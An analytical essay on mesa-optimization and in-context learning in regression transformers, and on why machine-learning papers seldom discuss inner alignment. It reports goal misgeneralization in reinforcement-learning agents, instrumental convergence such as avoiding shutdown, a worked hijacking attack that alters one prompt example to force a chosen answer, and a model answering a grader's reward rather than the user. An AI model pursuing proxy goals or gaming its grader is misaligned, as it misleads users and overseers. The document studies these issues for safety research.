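Another commenter in the thread granted that the network technically optimizes something but thought this missed what people fear about optimizers. Much of that fear concerns instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. It arises when a system predicts how its outputs would affect the world and ranks them by those effects. Most functions have nothing to do with the world. The commenter's example was (x² − 2)². A program that minimizes it finds the square root of 2, and a more powerful version would find more decimal places.

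The regression transformers are in the same position. The examples in the prompt are fixed before the forward pass starts, and no output can change them, so the only way to reduce the error is to fit them better. An agent in a maze is different because each move changes what it can reach next.

The post's author replied that the 2019 definition does not mention power-seeking. If optimizers had to seek power, gradient descent on a network's weights would not count as one, even though it is the base optimizer the theory starts from. The commenter did not dispute the definition but repeated that it fails to pick out the dangerous cases. The two by then agreed on most points about the network but still disagreed about what counts as news.

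In another reply in the thread, a commenter distinguished two reasons for doubting that training would ever produce a dangerous mesa-optimizer. The first is that an internal optimization algorithm might be too inefficient or unnatural for training to find. The second is that, even if training produces optimizers, it may favor ones that only improve their predictions over ones that optimize for consequences. The commenter argued that the regression result removes the first reason but not the second. The commenter also predicted that someone would find consequence-driven optimizers in Decision Transformers, which learn to choose actions from records of past actions and rewards, but acknowledged that nobody had yet.

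I would only add that the regression result is weaker against the efficiency doubt than it sounds. 

Every training prompt was a regression problem, and a linear attention layer can do little besides something like a gradient step, so training could have produced few other solutions, unlike the training of a language model. The distinction between predictions and consequences is sound, but it concerns how much harm a mismatch could do. A mismatch is still possible, because an inner process that only fits data can fit the wrong data.

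### A test with several losses

The post's author took the point about retargetability seriously enough to propose a test. Suppose someone found a circuit in a transformer that switched between gradient descent on absolute error, squared error and the largest error, depending on the prompt. Would that be enough to call it an optimizer? What if no prompt could make it switch, but changing one parameter inside the network could? How much of the circuit could one change before it became a different circuit? The author suspected that there is no sharp cutoff, as with most definitions in the field.

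No one seems to have run exactly this test, but several studies are similar. Bai and colleagues constructed a transformer that computes summary statistics of the prompt to decide whether the task is regression or classification, then accordingly runs linear or logistic regression, which minimize different losses. They also observed this kind of selection in transformers they trained.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, went further in theory. They proved that for any continuous function f, some softmax attention layer can approximate

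f(w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

for every example i, as long as the numbers stay within bounds. If f is the derivative of a loss, this is the gradient for that example. Squared error fits the theorem directly. Absolute error needs some smoothing because its derivative jumps at zero, and the largest error doesn't fit because it is not a sum of separate terms for each example.

A layer of this kind would still need new weights for each new loss. To avoid that, Hu and colleagues put the weight matrices of the desired attention head into the prompt. A two-layer network with frozen weights reads them and reproduces the head's output to any desired precision, so changing the prompt changes the algorithm. Their experiments confirmed this for linear regression, ridge regression and lasso, which tends to set many coefficients to zero. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they call this the "prompt-programmable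 mode". A 2026 paper on the same idea, *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, treats prompts as programs and proves that a fixed transformer can combine simple programs into more complex ones.

Such a network would probably satisfy nostalgebraist, but it is an odd candidate for misalignment. The researchers designed the weights and the prompts, so the proof shows what a transformer can represent but not what training finds. And because the algorithm is in the prompt, the user supplies the objective, and training has not selected one that could be wrong.

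The nearest thing to the test in trained models is from July 2026. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, trained transformers on data from several hidden regimes and kept the form of the prompt the same. Each regime favored a different method:

- ridge regression;
- lasso;
- Huber regression, which gives outliers less influence by counting large errors linearly instead of squaring them;
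- k-nearest neighbors, which averages the labels of the most similar examples.

The models' answers shifted toward the method that suited the regime, and this shift largely persisted when Zhang and Ma reworded and reordered the prompts. They could also shift the answers by activation patching, which replaces signals inside the network with signals from another run. This resembles the forum author's idea of redirecting the network by changing something inside it.

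It still falls short of what the forum author described. A model can give Huber-like answers without minimizing a Huber loss, and nearest neighbors doesn't fit a model by minimizing a loss. The switch also depends on the data. With the labels 1, 2 and 9, a model that moved its answer from the mean, 4, toward the median, 2, might only have inferred that 9 was an outlier, which would serve the training objective well. The proposed test requires changing the loss while keeping the data the same.

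### Whether language models do anything similar

All of these networks are small or purpose-built. A 2023 forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, asks whether the theory applies to GPT. It accepts the result for one linear layer, where von Oswald and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 1 (a perfect match up to scale) between the trained layer and gradient descent. But it considers the result less surprising than it looks, because one gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear operation, which is what such a layer is built to perform.

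The match gets worse as the networks become more realistic. With several layers, the similarity to plain gradient descent no longer reaches 1, and von Oswald and colleagues restored it by switching to the variant that also transforms the inputs. The post questions this switch because the variant has extra parameters to adjust. With softmax attention, or with feed-forward layers in front, the similarity falls short of 1 again. The post objects, "Almost-1 and 1 are different numbers". That is too strict a standard for a claim about approximation, but it is fair to ask what else would fit equally well.

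Dragutinović and colleagues later explained part of the gap. They trained a softmax attention layer on a classification task with five classes and 100 examples per prompt, and it behaved almost exactly like one step of kernel gradient descent, a version in which examples closer to the query count for more. The step size also adapts to how many examples lie close to the query, which a linear layer cannot do. Plain gradient descent may therefore have been the wrong comparison for softmax attention. However, their algorithm has two adjustable numbers, compared with one for plain gradient descent, and some of the trained layers instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. They leave networks with several layers, and the role of feed-forward layers, to future work.

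The post mainly objects to the task. A regression prompt contains the whole problem, but a language model that sees a few countries with their capitals already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the examples mostly show it which question to answer. The post asks which inner model the language model would be training if it did this by gradient descent, what the loss would be, and how it would get that loss from words. The post also examines a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, which claimed that GPT models do learn in context by gradient descent. According to the post, the paper's algebra can rewrite any attention layer as a gradient update, so it makes the claim true just by relabeling the layer.

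In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They point out that even if some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent, ordinary pretraining may not produce them, and they give three kinds of evidence that it doesn't.

Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but when the researchers put eight examples into the prompt in ten different orders, the model's output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after training with optimizers that depend on order. Next, the researchers compared the model's answers with those of copies fine-tuned on the same one to eight examples. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between a prompted and a fine-tuned model than between two prompts with the same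 examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also learned more slowly than prompting, reaching 42 percent accuracy on a news classification task with 8 examples and 69 percent with 512. Finally, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99 percent zeros at LLaMA's size, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

These tests are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but weaker evidence against a small inner optimizer. The sparsity argument is the weakest, because a network can perform the same computation in rotated coordinates, where the zeros disappear. Order sensitivity is not decisive either, because in many transformers each token can only use earlier ones, and von Oswald and colleagues found that stacking their construction in such a network gives an unusual optimizer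 that processes the data as they arrive. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only part of one layer, with similar results, but they could not search every part of the model where an inner learner might be. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

Whether pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent is still an open question, and no study seems to have shown that they do. *Illusion or Algorithm?*, a 2025 study of the Pythia language models at several sizes and stages of training, calls the mechanism of in-context learning "both controversial and poorly understood". In January 2026, *Context Collapse* still listed gradient descent alongside a rival account, in which the model averages over hypotheses that fit the prompt, and the experiments it cited in support of gradient descent were on regression. Zhang and Ma say that their results do not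 establish the same kind of switching in pretrained language models.

If language models don't run the optimizer found in the regression transformers, the regression papers give no reason to look for a misaligned objective in language models. In that case, we also can't infer that a language model's objective, if it has one, matches its training loss just because a small network's inner loss does.

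### Who actually holds this view

The case for leaving the framing aside is therefore good for the one-layer regression models and reasonable for the deeper ones. But it can explain why researchers leave the framing aside only if they believe it, and little in their papers suggests that they do. von Oswald and colleagues come closest when they say that the two objectives coincide, but they say this as part of their hypothesis and don't offer it as a reason to ignore alignment. When they mention risks, they decline to comment on them but don't say that there are none.

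Johannes von Oswald, the first author, also replied under the forum post. He thanked the post's author, agreed that the mechanistic claims hold only for attention-only transformers on simple problems, and mentioned plans for language experiments and for testing the hypothesis in pretrained models. He did not discuss goals, though the argument about retargetability may not have started by then. Dragutinović and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for "so-called mesa-learning", which suggests some distance from the term, but they don't explain it.

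The vocabulary of these papers is some evidence that the researchers did not believe the models have no objective. A researcher who agreed with nostalgebraist would be unlikely to call a line-fitting transformer a mesa-optimizer, and even less likely to write down its mesa-objective. Someone who thought that the objective exists and is obviously right could comfortably use both terms, so if any version of the argument influenced these researchers, it was probably that one. The people who spelled out the other versions were commenting on a forum for readers who already cared about inner alignment.

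## Publication norms and separate research communities

The argument about retargetability took place in forum comments, while the researchers whose model it concerned publish at machine-learning conferences. This separation may explain why in-context learning researchers rarely adopt the inner-alignment framing. They may have had no reason to discuss learned objectives where they publish, rather than having decided that the subject doesn't matter.

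The strongest version of this explanation assumes an author who is interested in whether the learned objective could be wrong. A proof that training converges to gradient descent is a recognizable contribution, and reviewers know how to check it. Discussing whether the objective could be wrong requires terms that many reviewers have never seen, and it gives them something extra to object to. No rule requires the discussion, and the readers who would value it most are on the forum. So the author leaves it out, and so does the next author, after reading several papers on mesa-optimization that never mention misalignment. This could even explain the remark, later dropped, in which von Oswald and colleagues declined to comment on risks.

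Part of the explanation is published rules, which anyone can check. The rest is about what authors expect from reviewers and employers, for which there is much less evidence.

### What the conferences ask about harm

NeurIPS, where Zheng and colleagues published their paper, rejects submissions that leave out its checklist. In the 2026 edition, one of the sixteen questions is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and justify the answer in a sentence or two. N/A here means that the work has no societal impact. Neither no nor N/A is in itself a reason for rejection.

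The guidelines under the question are lenient toward theorists. The organizers expect many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications", and they want authors to point out harms to which their work has a direct path. For example, someone who improves image generators could reasonably mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a better general method for training networks doesn't have to mention that it would also speed up the training of deepfake generators. A theorem about one layer of linear attention is much closer to the general training method.

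NeurIPS also publishes a handbook with a list of harms for authors to consider. Its safety entry covers technologies that could injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse. The list also includes people using a system to deceive others through fraud or impersonation, but it doesn't include a model misleading its own developers. The closest match to inner alignment is a checklist item on harms that occur when people use a technology as intended but it gives incorrect results. A model with the wrong mesa-objective could cause such harm, but so could any model that makes mistakes.

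ICML formally goes further, since its 2026 rules require every author to include an impact statement. But the rules also provide a two-sentence statement that authors may copy when a paper's consequences are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning. It ends by mentioning many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to add, since ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper, but authors with nothing to add can meet the requirement by copying the standard text.

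The page limit is a weak reason to leave out a paragraph on risk, because ICML doesn't count the impact statement toward its eight pages and NeurIPS lets authors put the discussion in the supplementary material.

Zheng and colleagues, for example, filled in the 2024 checklist for their theory paper. Its wording on societal impact was almost the same. They answered yes to the question about positive and negative impacts and referred readers to their final section, where the only discussion is one sentence saying that they see no direct social impact. By the checklist's own definition, NA would have been the more literal answer. A separate question asks about safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. They answered NA and explained, "This paper poses no such risks," which is surely right for a one-layer model trained on synthetic sequences.

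These rules make it easy to avoid discussing risk, but they do much less to explain the missing experiments, because they concern the consequences of publishing research, whereas inner alignment is primarily a question about the trained model. Zheng and colleagues could have given the same answers and still tested their transformer against a rival objective. They could have reported the test in the section on simulations without discussing effects on society.

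### What reviewers look for

The official acceptance criteria are broad. ICML asks for original, rigorous work of interest to the machine-learning community, with claims supported by reproducible experiments or sound theory. Its topic list includes safety under trustworthy machine learning. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible negative impact.

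One NeurIPS rule could discourage researchers from testing whether a model has learned the wrong objective. In 2026, authors have to choose a contribution type, and reviewers judge the paper accordingly. A paper whose contribution is analyses and proofs counts as theory, while one that explains why something failed or did not appear would probably count as a negative result, for which the handbook sets a high bar. A researcher who tested the standard regression transformer for a proxy objective would probably find none, because the task leaves so little room for one, and would then have to convince reviewers that this was worth knowing. The handbook is too recent to have influenced papers from 2022 to 2024, but null results were probably no easier to publish then.

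A field's rules don't cover everything it rewards. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study of what influential papers present as their merits. The researchers examined more than 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and identified 59 values that the papers appealed to. The most common were performance, generalization and quantitative evidence. Fifteen of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and one discussed its project's negative potential.

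Deciding which value a sentence appeals to takes judgment, so two annotators coded 40 percent of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.61 means that the annotators agreed in about 80 percent of cases. That is good enough to trust a gap as large as the one between 15 papers and one, and too rough for fine distinctions between similar values.

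All 100 papers are older than GPT-3, so the study contains no research on in-context learning as the term is used here. It is still useful as a base rate. If almost no influential paper discussed what could go wrong, we should expect a paper on regression transformers not to discuss risk either, whatever its authors think. Suppose that researchers who consider inner alignment unimportant never mention it, and that those who consider it important mention it in one paper out of ten. A paper from the first group is then only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely to omit inner alignment as a paper from the second, so we learn very little about an author's opinion from the omission.

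It would help to know whether papers that appeal to the usual values do better. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to find values in a larger collection of abstracts from several fields and years. It leaves for future work whether these values correlate with citations, funding, seniority and patterns of coauthorship, which are the links the social explanation needs.

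### The missing reviews

Peer reviews would be better evidence than rules or averages, because they show what reviewers wanted from particular authors. A reviewer might have asked Zheng and colleagues what else their transformer could be optimizing, or told von Oswald and colleagues to cut the remark about risks. A search turned up no reviews of either paper, although the conference page for Zheng and colleagues' paper links to OpenReview, the site NeurIPS uses for reviewing. It therefore remains unknown what the reviewers praised and whether any of them raised safety.

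Von Oswald and colleagues gave a talk on *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* at a 2024 workshop on the mathematical and empirical understanding of large models, held at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The abstract defines mesa-optimization as a learned process with two steps, "the construction of an internal learning objective" and its solution by optimization, and attributes this process to transformers. The organizers chose this paper for a talk, so their community doesn't seem to find the topic embarrassing, though the organizers may have cared only about the second step.

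The only published remark about reviewers is a guess in the forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*. The post notes that von Oswald and colleagues, in their first paper on the subject, acknowledge that their pairs of numbers don't match the usual format of in-context learning, and it suggests that they added this "perhaps in response to reviewer comments". Even if the guess is right, the reviewers were asking about the format of the prompt, which doesn't show whether they cared what objective the model was minimizing.

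### Shared citations, separate authors

Inner-alignment research developed largely outside the conferences. The problem has been discussed publicly since at least 2016, under names such as "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers". The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues circulated as a preprint, and Zheng and colleagues still cited it as one five years later. Much of the work that followed appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss AI alignment work.

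In-context learning researchers do cite this work, mostly for its vocabulary. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as "implicit meta-optimization" and adds "aka mesa-optimization", citing the 2019 paper. The "aka" makes the term a synonym for a concept machine learning readers already know. Safety readers were also interested in work on in-context learning. In the discussion of *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, they compared the regression result with earlier work on in-context reinforcement learning and found its evidence about mechanism the more interesting part.

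Citations are weak evidence of whether two groups work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) makes this argument for studying coauthorship. People cite a paper for many reasons, including politeness and disagreement, while coauthors have to engage with each other's research. The study maps the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, so its method is more useful here than its subject. No one seems to have made a similar map for in-context learning theory and inner alignment.

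A very small version is easy to make from the author lists of a few papers.

| Papers compared | Authors in common | Other contact |
|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, and Vladymyrov and colleagues | 3 | The second paper cites the group's earlier work |
| von Oswald and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, and Hubinger and colleagues | 0 | The first paper cites the second |
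| Zheng and colleagues and Hubinger and colleagues | 0 | The first paper cites the second |
| Langosco and colleagues, described below, and Hubinger and colleagues | 0 | Hubinger advised the project |

The zeros in the second and third rows are consistent with two communities that know of each other's papers but don't collaborate. The last row is a reason not to read too much into them. Langosco and colleagues work directly in the tradition of the 2019 paper, and their acknowledgments thank Evan Hubinger for guidance throughout the project. Judged by coauthorship alone, they would look as distant from Hubinger as Zheng and colleagues do.

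*Mind the Gap!* would also miss some people who could connect the two fields, such as a transformer theorist who once helped with a single safety paper. To keep its network dense enough to analyze, the study excludes everyone with only one paper in the collection, which leaves 4,564 authors (22 percent) and drops about 16,000.

### An agent that ignores the coin

Questions about learned goals do get published in other areas of machine learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which ICML published in 2022, examines whether agents trained to choose actions that bring a reward can pursue the wrong goal. Conferences and their reviewers therefore probably aren't keeping such questions out of research on in-context learning.

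The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so running to the end of the level always led to the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent avoided the obstacles as skillfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

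Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. This supports the idea that the original agent could have learned to seek the coin, but that nothing in its training required it to.

Either a goal of running right or a goal of touching the end wall would explain the agent's behavior. To distinguish them, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, a part of the system trained with the agent to estimate how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to moments when the agent was touching the wall, before passing through. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, even though training had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin.

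Two other experiments resemble the maze with the red doors. In one, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In the other, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since the training reward fits "find yellow things" as well as "find lines".

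In the last game, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training had two chests for each key, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test had two keys for each chest, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. The proxy here, collecting keys, was a means to the original goal, and the agent kept pursuing it when it no longer helped.

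### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues also needed a definition that separates an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. On the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function R. On the second, it is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over the possibilities:

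p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

They tested this in a small grid where an agent walks to a goal square. One simulated agent kept walking to the square where the goal had been during training. Its path had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path is about eight million times more probable if the agent has a goal. Another agent had memorized its route and behaved randomly when it started from a different square. Its path had negative log-probabilities of 72 and 69, so the device explanation was somewhat better. The calculation can therefore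 be used to distinguish between these two agents, even though both fail to collect the reward.

The calculation requires a list of possible goals and how plausible each one is. Such a list is manageable in a grid, where any square could be the goal, but Langosco and colleagues admit that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. For the video games, they relied on judgment and follow-up experiments like the one with the wall.

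### What was different about the coin

The CoinRun study and the regression studies differ in their task, their authors and their framing. All three could have mattered.

Langosco and colleagues argue that researchers can study an agent's skill and its goal separately in reinforcement learning, and that this is much harder in supervised learning, which includes regression. They also say that goal misgeneralization can arise only if training is varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills and there is a proxy for the reward. Standard regression easily meets the first condition but has no such proxy.

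Like regression, the standard maze game has no built-in proxy objective. The cheese is in a random spot, so an agent trained on the game has no reason to prefer a corner. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese to the corner to create a proxy. An in-context learning researcher could do the same to regression by fixing one coordinate at zero in every training prompt. The task therefore explains why nobody came across a proxy objective in regression by accident, but not why nobody created one deliberately.

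*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* was funded in part by the AI Safety Camp, a program that brings people together for safety projects, and by Open Philanthropy, a foundation. The camp also introduced most of the authors to each other. The idea for the paper's maze with the cheese came from a 2020 post by Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, and the keys and chests came from a 2019 post there titled *A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment*. The authors started with a failure and looked for a system that would show it, while researchers on in-context learning started with a system whose abilities they wanted to explain.

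*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the ICML paper by Langosco and colleagues, took its title from a term that Hubinger had used on the forum. The final version uses "goal misgeneralization", a term Rohin Shah proposed, and presents the problem as a kind of failure to generalize beyond the training data. Langosco and colleagues listed the paper at ICML under robustness and deep reinforcement learning, and under a heading that includes fairness and safety. They write that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization, and explain in a footnote that they wanted a term that doesn't depend on a notion of optimization. This meant they didn't have to prove anything about the inside of the network, and it connected the paper to generalization, one of the values researchers appeal to most in influential papers.

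However, they were open about their motives. In the introduction they call the problem especially concerning for the safety of advanced AI, and mention human disempowerment and systems that might prevent their operators from shutting them down. They cite forum posts alongside ordinary machine-learning papers. ICML accepted the paper with all of this in it, so any taboo on the subject in 2022 can't have been very strict.

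One accepted paper shows that publication was possible, but not how hard it was. Nobody sees the papers that reviewers rejected or the ones that researchers never wrote because they expected rejection. Reinforcement learning reviewers may also be more open to talk of goals than learning theory reviewers, since they regularly work with agents and rewards. Still, the comparison suggests that researchers' aims explain the framing's rarity better than resistance from conferences does. The researchers who wanted to study wrong goals found a task that could show them, changed some of their vocabulary, and were published.

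### Careers and reputation

The rest of the social explanation is mostly conjecture. A young theorist might worry that an interest in misaligned objectives would look unserious to a hiring committee. Another researcher might like the word "mesa-optimizer" because it sounds new, without wanting to join the debate that comes with it. Either could be true of some people, but no one has published interviews or surveys showing how many.

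Zheng and colleagues thank Chinese public science foundations and universities for funding, while money for the coin experiments came largely from organizations concerned with AI risk. This difference fits two explanations equally well: people study what their funders care about, or they choose a subject first and then apply to whoever supports it.

Johannes von Oswald's reply to his critics on the forum counts against the worry about reputation, since he would probably have stayed away if he thought contact with the safety community would damage his standing. It seems more likely that he had read the safety literature, didn't mind being associated with it, and was more interested in how the algorithm works.

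Better evidence may soon be available. For papers accepted in 2026, ICML publishes the original submission, the reviews, and the authors' replies. If authors cut a passage on learned objectives after submission, readers will be able to see whether a reviewer asked them to.

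## Studies that join the two questions, and what they gained

The two communities overlap somewhat. Safety researchers have studied in-context learning since at least 2022. Johannes von Oswald's papers applied the term "mesa-optimizer" to transformers that fit lines to data. Later, he and David Krueger, who had worked on the coin experiment, co-wrote a paper on transformers that perform regression.

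Studies that join the two questions make it possible to ask whether the alignment question changes what researchers find. A safety motive can lead researchers to test a model on different prompts, or only to add a paragraph to the paper's introduction.

### Induction heads and the missing optimizer

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) was openly motivated by the hope that reverse engineering neural networks would help people be confident in their safety. It found that in-context learning in small language models relies mainly on induction heads, which are attention mechanisms that look for earlier places where the current token appeared and copy what came next. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely.

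Some people in the safety community had worried that in-context learning might be mesa-optimization. In "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), Olsson and colleagues replied that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". Later that year, von Oswald and colleagues found gradient descent in transformers trained on regression tasks, but did not present it as a safety question.

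The findings on induction heads and mesa-optimizers are compatible. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues place the two at "two opposite extremes". An induction head needs the softmax to concentrate on the closest matches, while their optimizer works with linear attention, which uses every example. Copying works well on text because text is often repetitive, but it works badly on high-dimensional number sequences because close matches are rare. Ten evenly spaced examples cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.1, but a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion for the same spacing. The 2022 result on induction heads is therefore weak evidence about models trained on other data, and the researchers who reported it limited their claim about the main mechanism to small models. In models with more than 16 layers, they also saw a few heads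 that search for earlier matches but then make the matching token less likely.

They also wrote that even if a prompt only locates a behavior the model learned in training, that behavior could be "a surprising and unwanted off-distribution generalization". This point doesn't depend on finding an optimizer. Such a generalization is close to goal misgeneralization, and researchers could test for it without knowing how in-context learning works.

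These researchers studied the models' internals out of concern for safety, but they treated mesa-optimization as a question about which mechanism a model uses. Once they found a different mechanism, they had no inner objective to examine.

### An agenda that keeps the questions in separate chapters

The clearest invitation to join the two questions is in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). This research agenda, written mainly for machine-learning researchers, describes 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The first challenge is that nobody understands in-context learning well enough to predict how it will change a model's behavior after release. For instance, a long prompt might enable a dangerous capability or bypass a safeguard.

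The agenda follows Hubinger and colleagues in describing mesa-optimization as a learned algorithm together with a learned objective. It then calls one question a key unknown: "for which mesa-objectives do transformers support mesa-optimization?" This question is about what transformers can do, since the next sentences discuss whether they can solve more complex learning tasks by mesa-optimization. Out of context, it could be mistaken for the question that the regression papers leave out, which is whether a learned objective might be the wrong one.

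The challenge ends with eight research questions, including which learning algorithms transformers can run, which properties of text produce in-context learning, and which toy settings would resemble language modeling better than linear regression, which the agenda describes as too simple. None is about whether a model's inner objective could differ from its training objective. The agenda discusses unwanted goals in its chapters on language-model agents and on finetuning.

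Lauro Langosco and David Krueger helped write the agenda, so unfamiliarity with the inner-alignment question can't be the reason. This suggests that a safety motive doesn't automatically lead researchers to that question. Even those who know it well may first want to find out what the mechanism is.

### Attacks on a line-fitting model

Usman Anwar and Krueger, who were first and last author on the agenda, then worked on regression transformers with von Oswald, Louis Kirsch and Spencer Frei. Their 2024 paper, *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied hijacking attacks, in which an attacker changes some examples in the prompt to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

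They proved that changing one example is enough for a trained layer of linear attention. The earlier example with a step size of 0.2 shows why. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3 give the answer 6. If an attacker changes the second label from 4 to y, the answer becomes

0.2 · (2·1·3 + y·2·3) = 1.2 + 1.2y.

To get the answer 30, the attacker can change the label y from 4 to 24, or leave the label at 4 and change the input from 2 to 12. The attacker can get any other number in the same way, because the layer cannot detect and ignore outliers.

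Anwar and colleagues also used attacks to compare algorithms. If two models run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should have the same effect on the other. In the example, least squares on (1, 2) and (12, 4) gives a slope of 50/145 and an answer of about 1.03. The attack that pushes a gradient step to 30 therefore damages least squares too, but it misses its target. (The changed label would fool both methods, since 0.2 is the ideal step size for the original inputs.)

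They applied this test to GPT-2-type transformers trained on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt. Attacks computed for a single gradient step made these models less accurate but didn't produce the intended answers. Attacks on the transformers also made their predictions quite different from those of least squares. The larger transformers therefore seem to run neither algorithm exactly, at least on such prompts.

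The test also revealed differences between models trained in the same way. Among models with three or six layers, an attack on one usually worked on another that differed only in its random starting weights. Among larger models, such attacks often failed to transfer, even though the models performed similarly on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that these larger models may have learned different algorithms, but acknowledge that the models could be running the same algorithm with different parameters, because attacks alone can't reveal the mechanism.

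This result matters for inner alignment, although the paper doesn't present it that way. The 2019 theory depends on training being unable to distinguish between models that agree on the training data. Here the same training recipe produced several such models, and only unusual prompts revealed the differences between them. Examining one model carefully would not necessarily show how another would behave.

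But the attacks don't show that any model was pursuing a wrong goal. A hijacked layer still takes its usual gradient step, but it treats a false example as genuine. A wrong assumption about the data explains the error, as it does with the false pairs.

In this study, the concern with safety changed the experiment. It led the researchers to prompts that someone measuring average accuracy would never have produced, and to a remedy, which was to train models on attacked prompts. Training against attacks that changed three examples gave considerable protection against attacks that changed seven, and adding this training at the end worked about as well as using it from the beginning. But the concern was mainly security. The paper mentions mesa-optimization once, in its account of earlier work, and doesn't examine what else a model might be minimizing.

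Theorists have since begun to study robustness to attacks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) frames it as a problem with a provably optimal solution. The field apparently now treats robustness as another property to optimize, much as it did with inner optimizers.

### Watching a solution form

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) belongs to developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form inside a model during training, partly in the hope of noticing dangerous changes early. The researchers studied small language models and in-context linear regression, tracking the local learning coefficient, which measures how much freedom the weights have near a solution.

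Suppose we keep all the weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In simple cases, the volume of this region shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ,

where λ is the coefficient. If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the region has a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second valley is flatter, so more settings of the weight do almost equally well. A change in λ during training can show that the model has moved to a different kind of solution, even when the loss has barely changed.

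The safety motive affects what these researchers measure, but it doesn't seem to have affected their choice of task. They chose the regression task because theorists know its best solution and small transformers perform well on it, and any theorist in the field could have given the same reasons. To study inner alignment, they would need a task in which two objectives fit the training data equally well. They could then look for when the model starts to favor one of them during training, and check whether λ changes at that point.

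### Whether a model works for its users or its grader

Safety researchers have begun to test learned objectives directly in large models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the outputs. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from the summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

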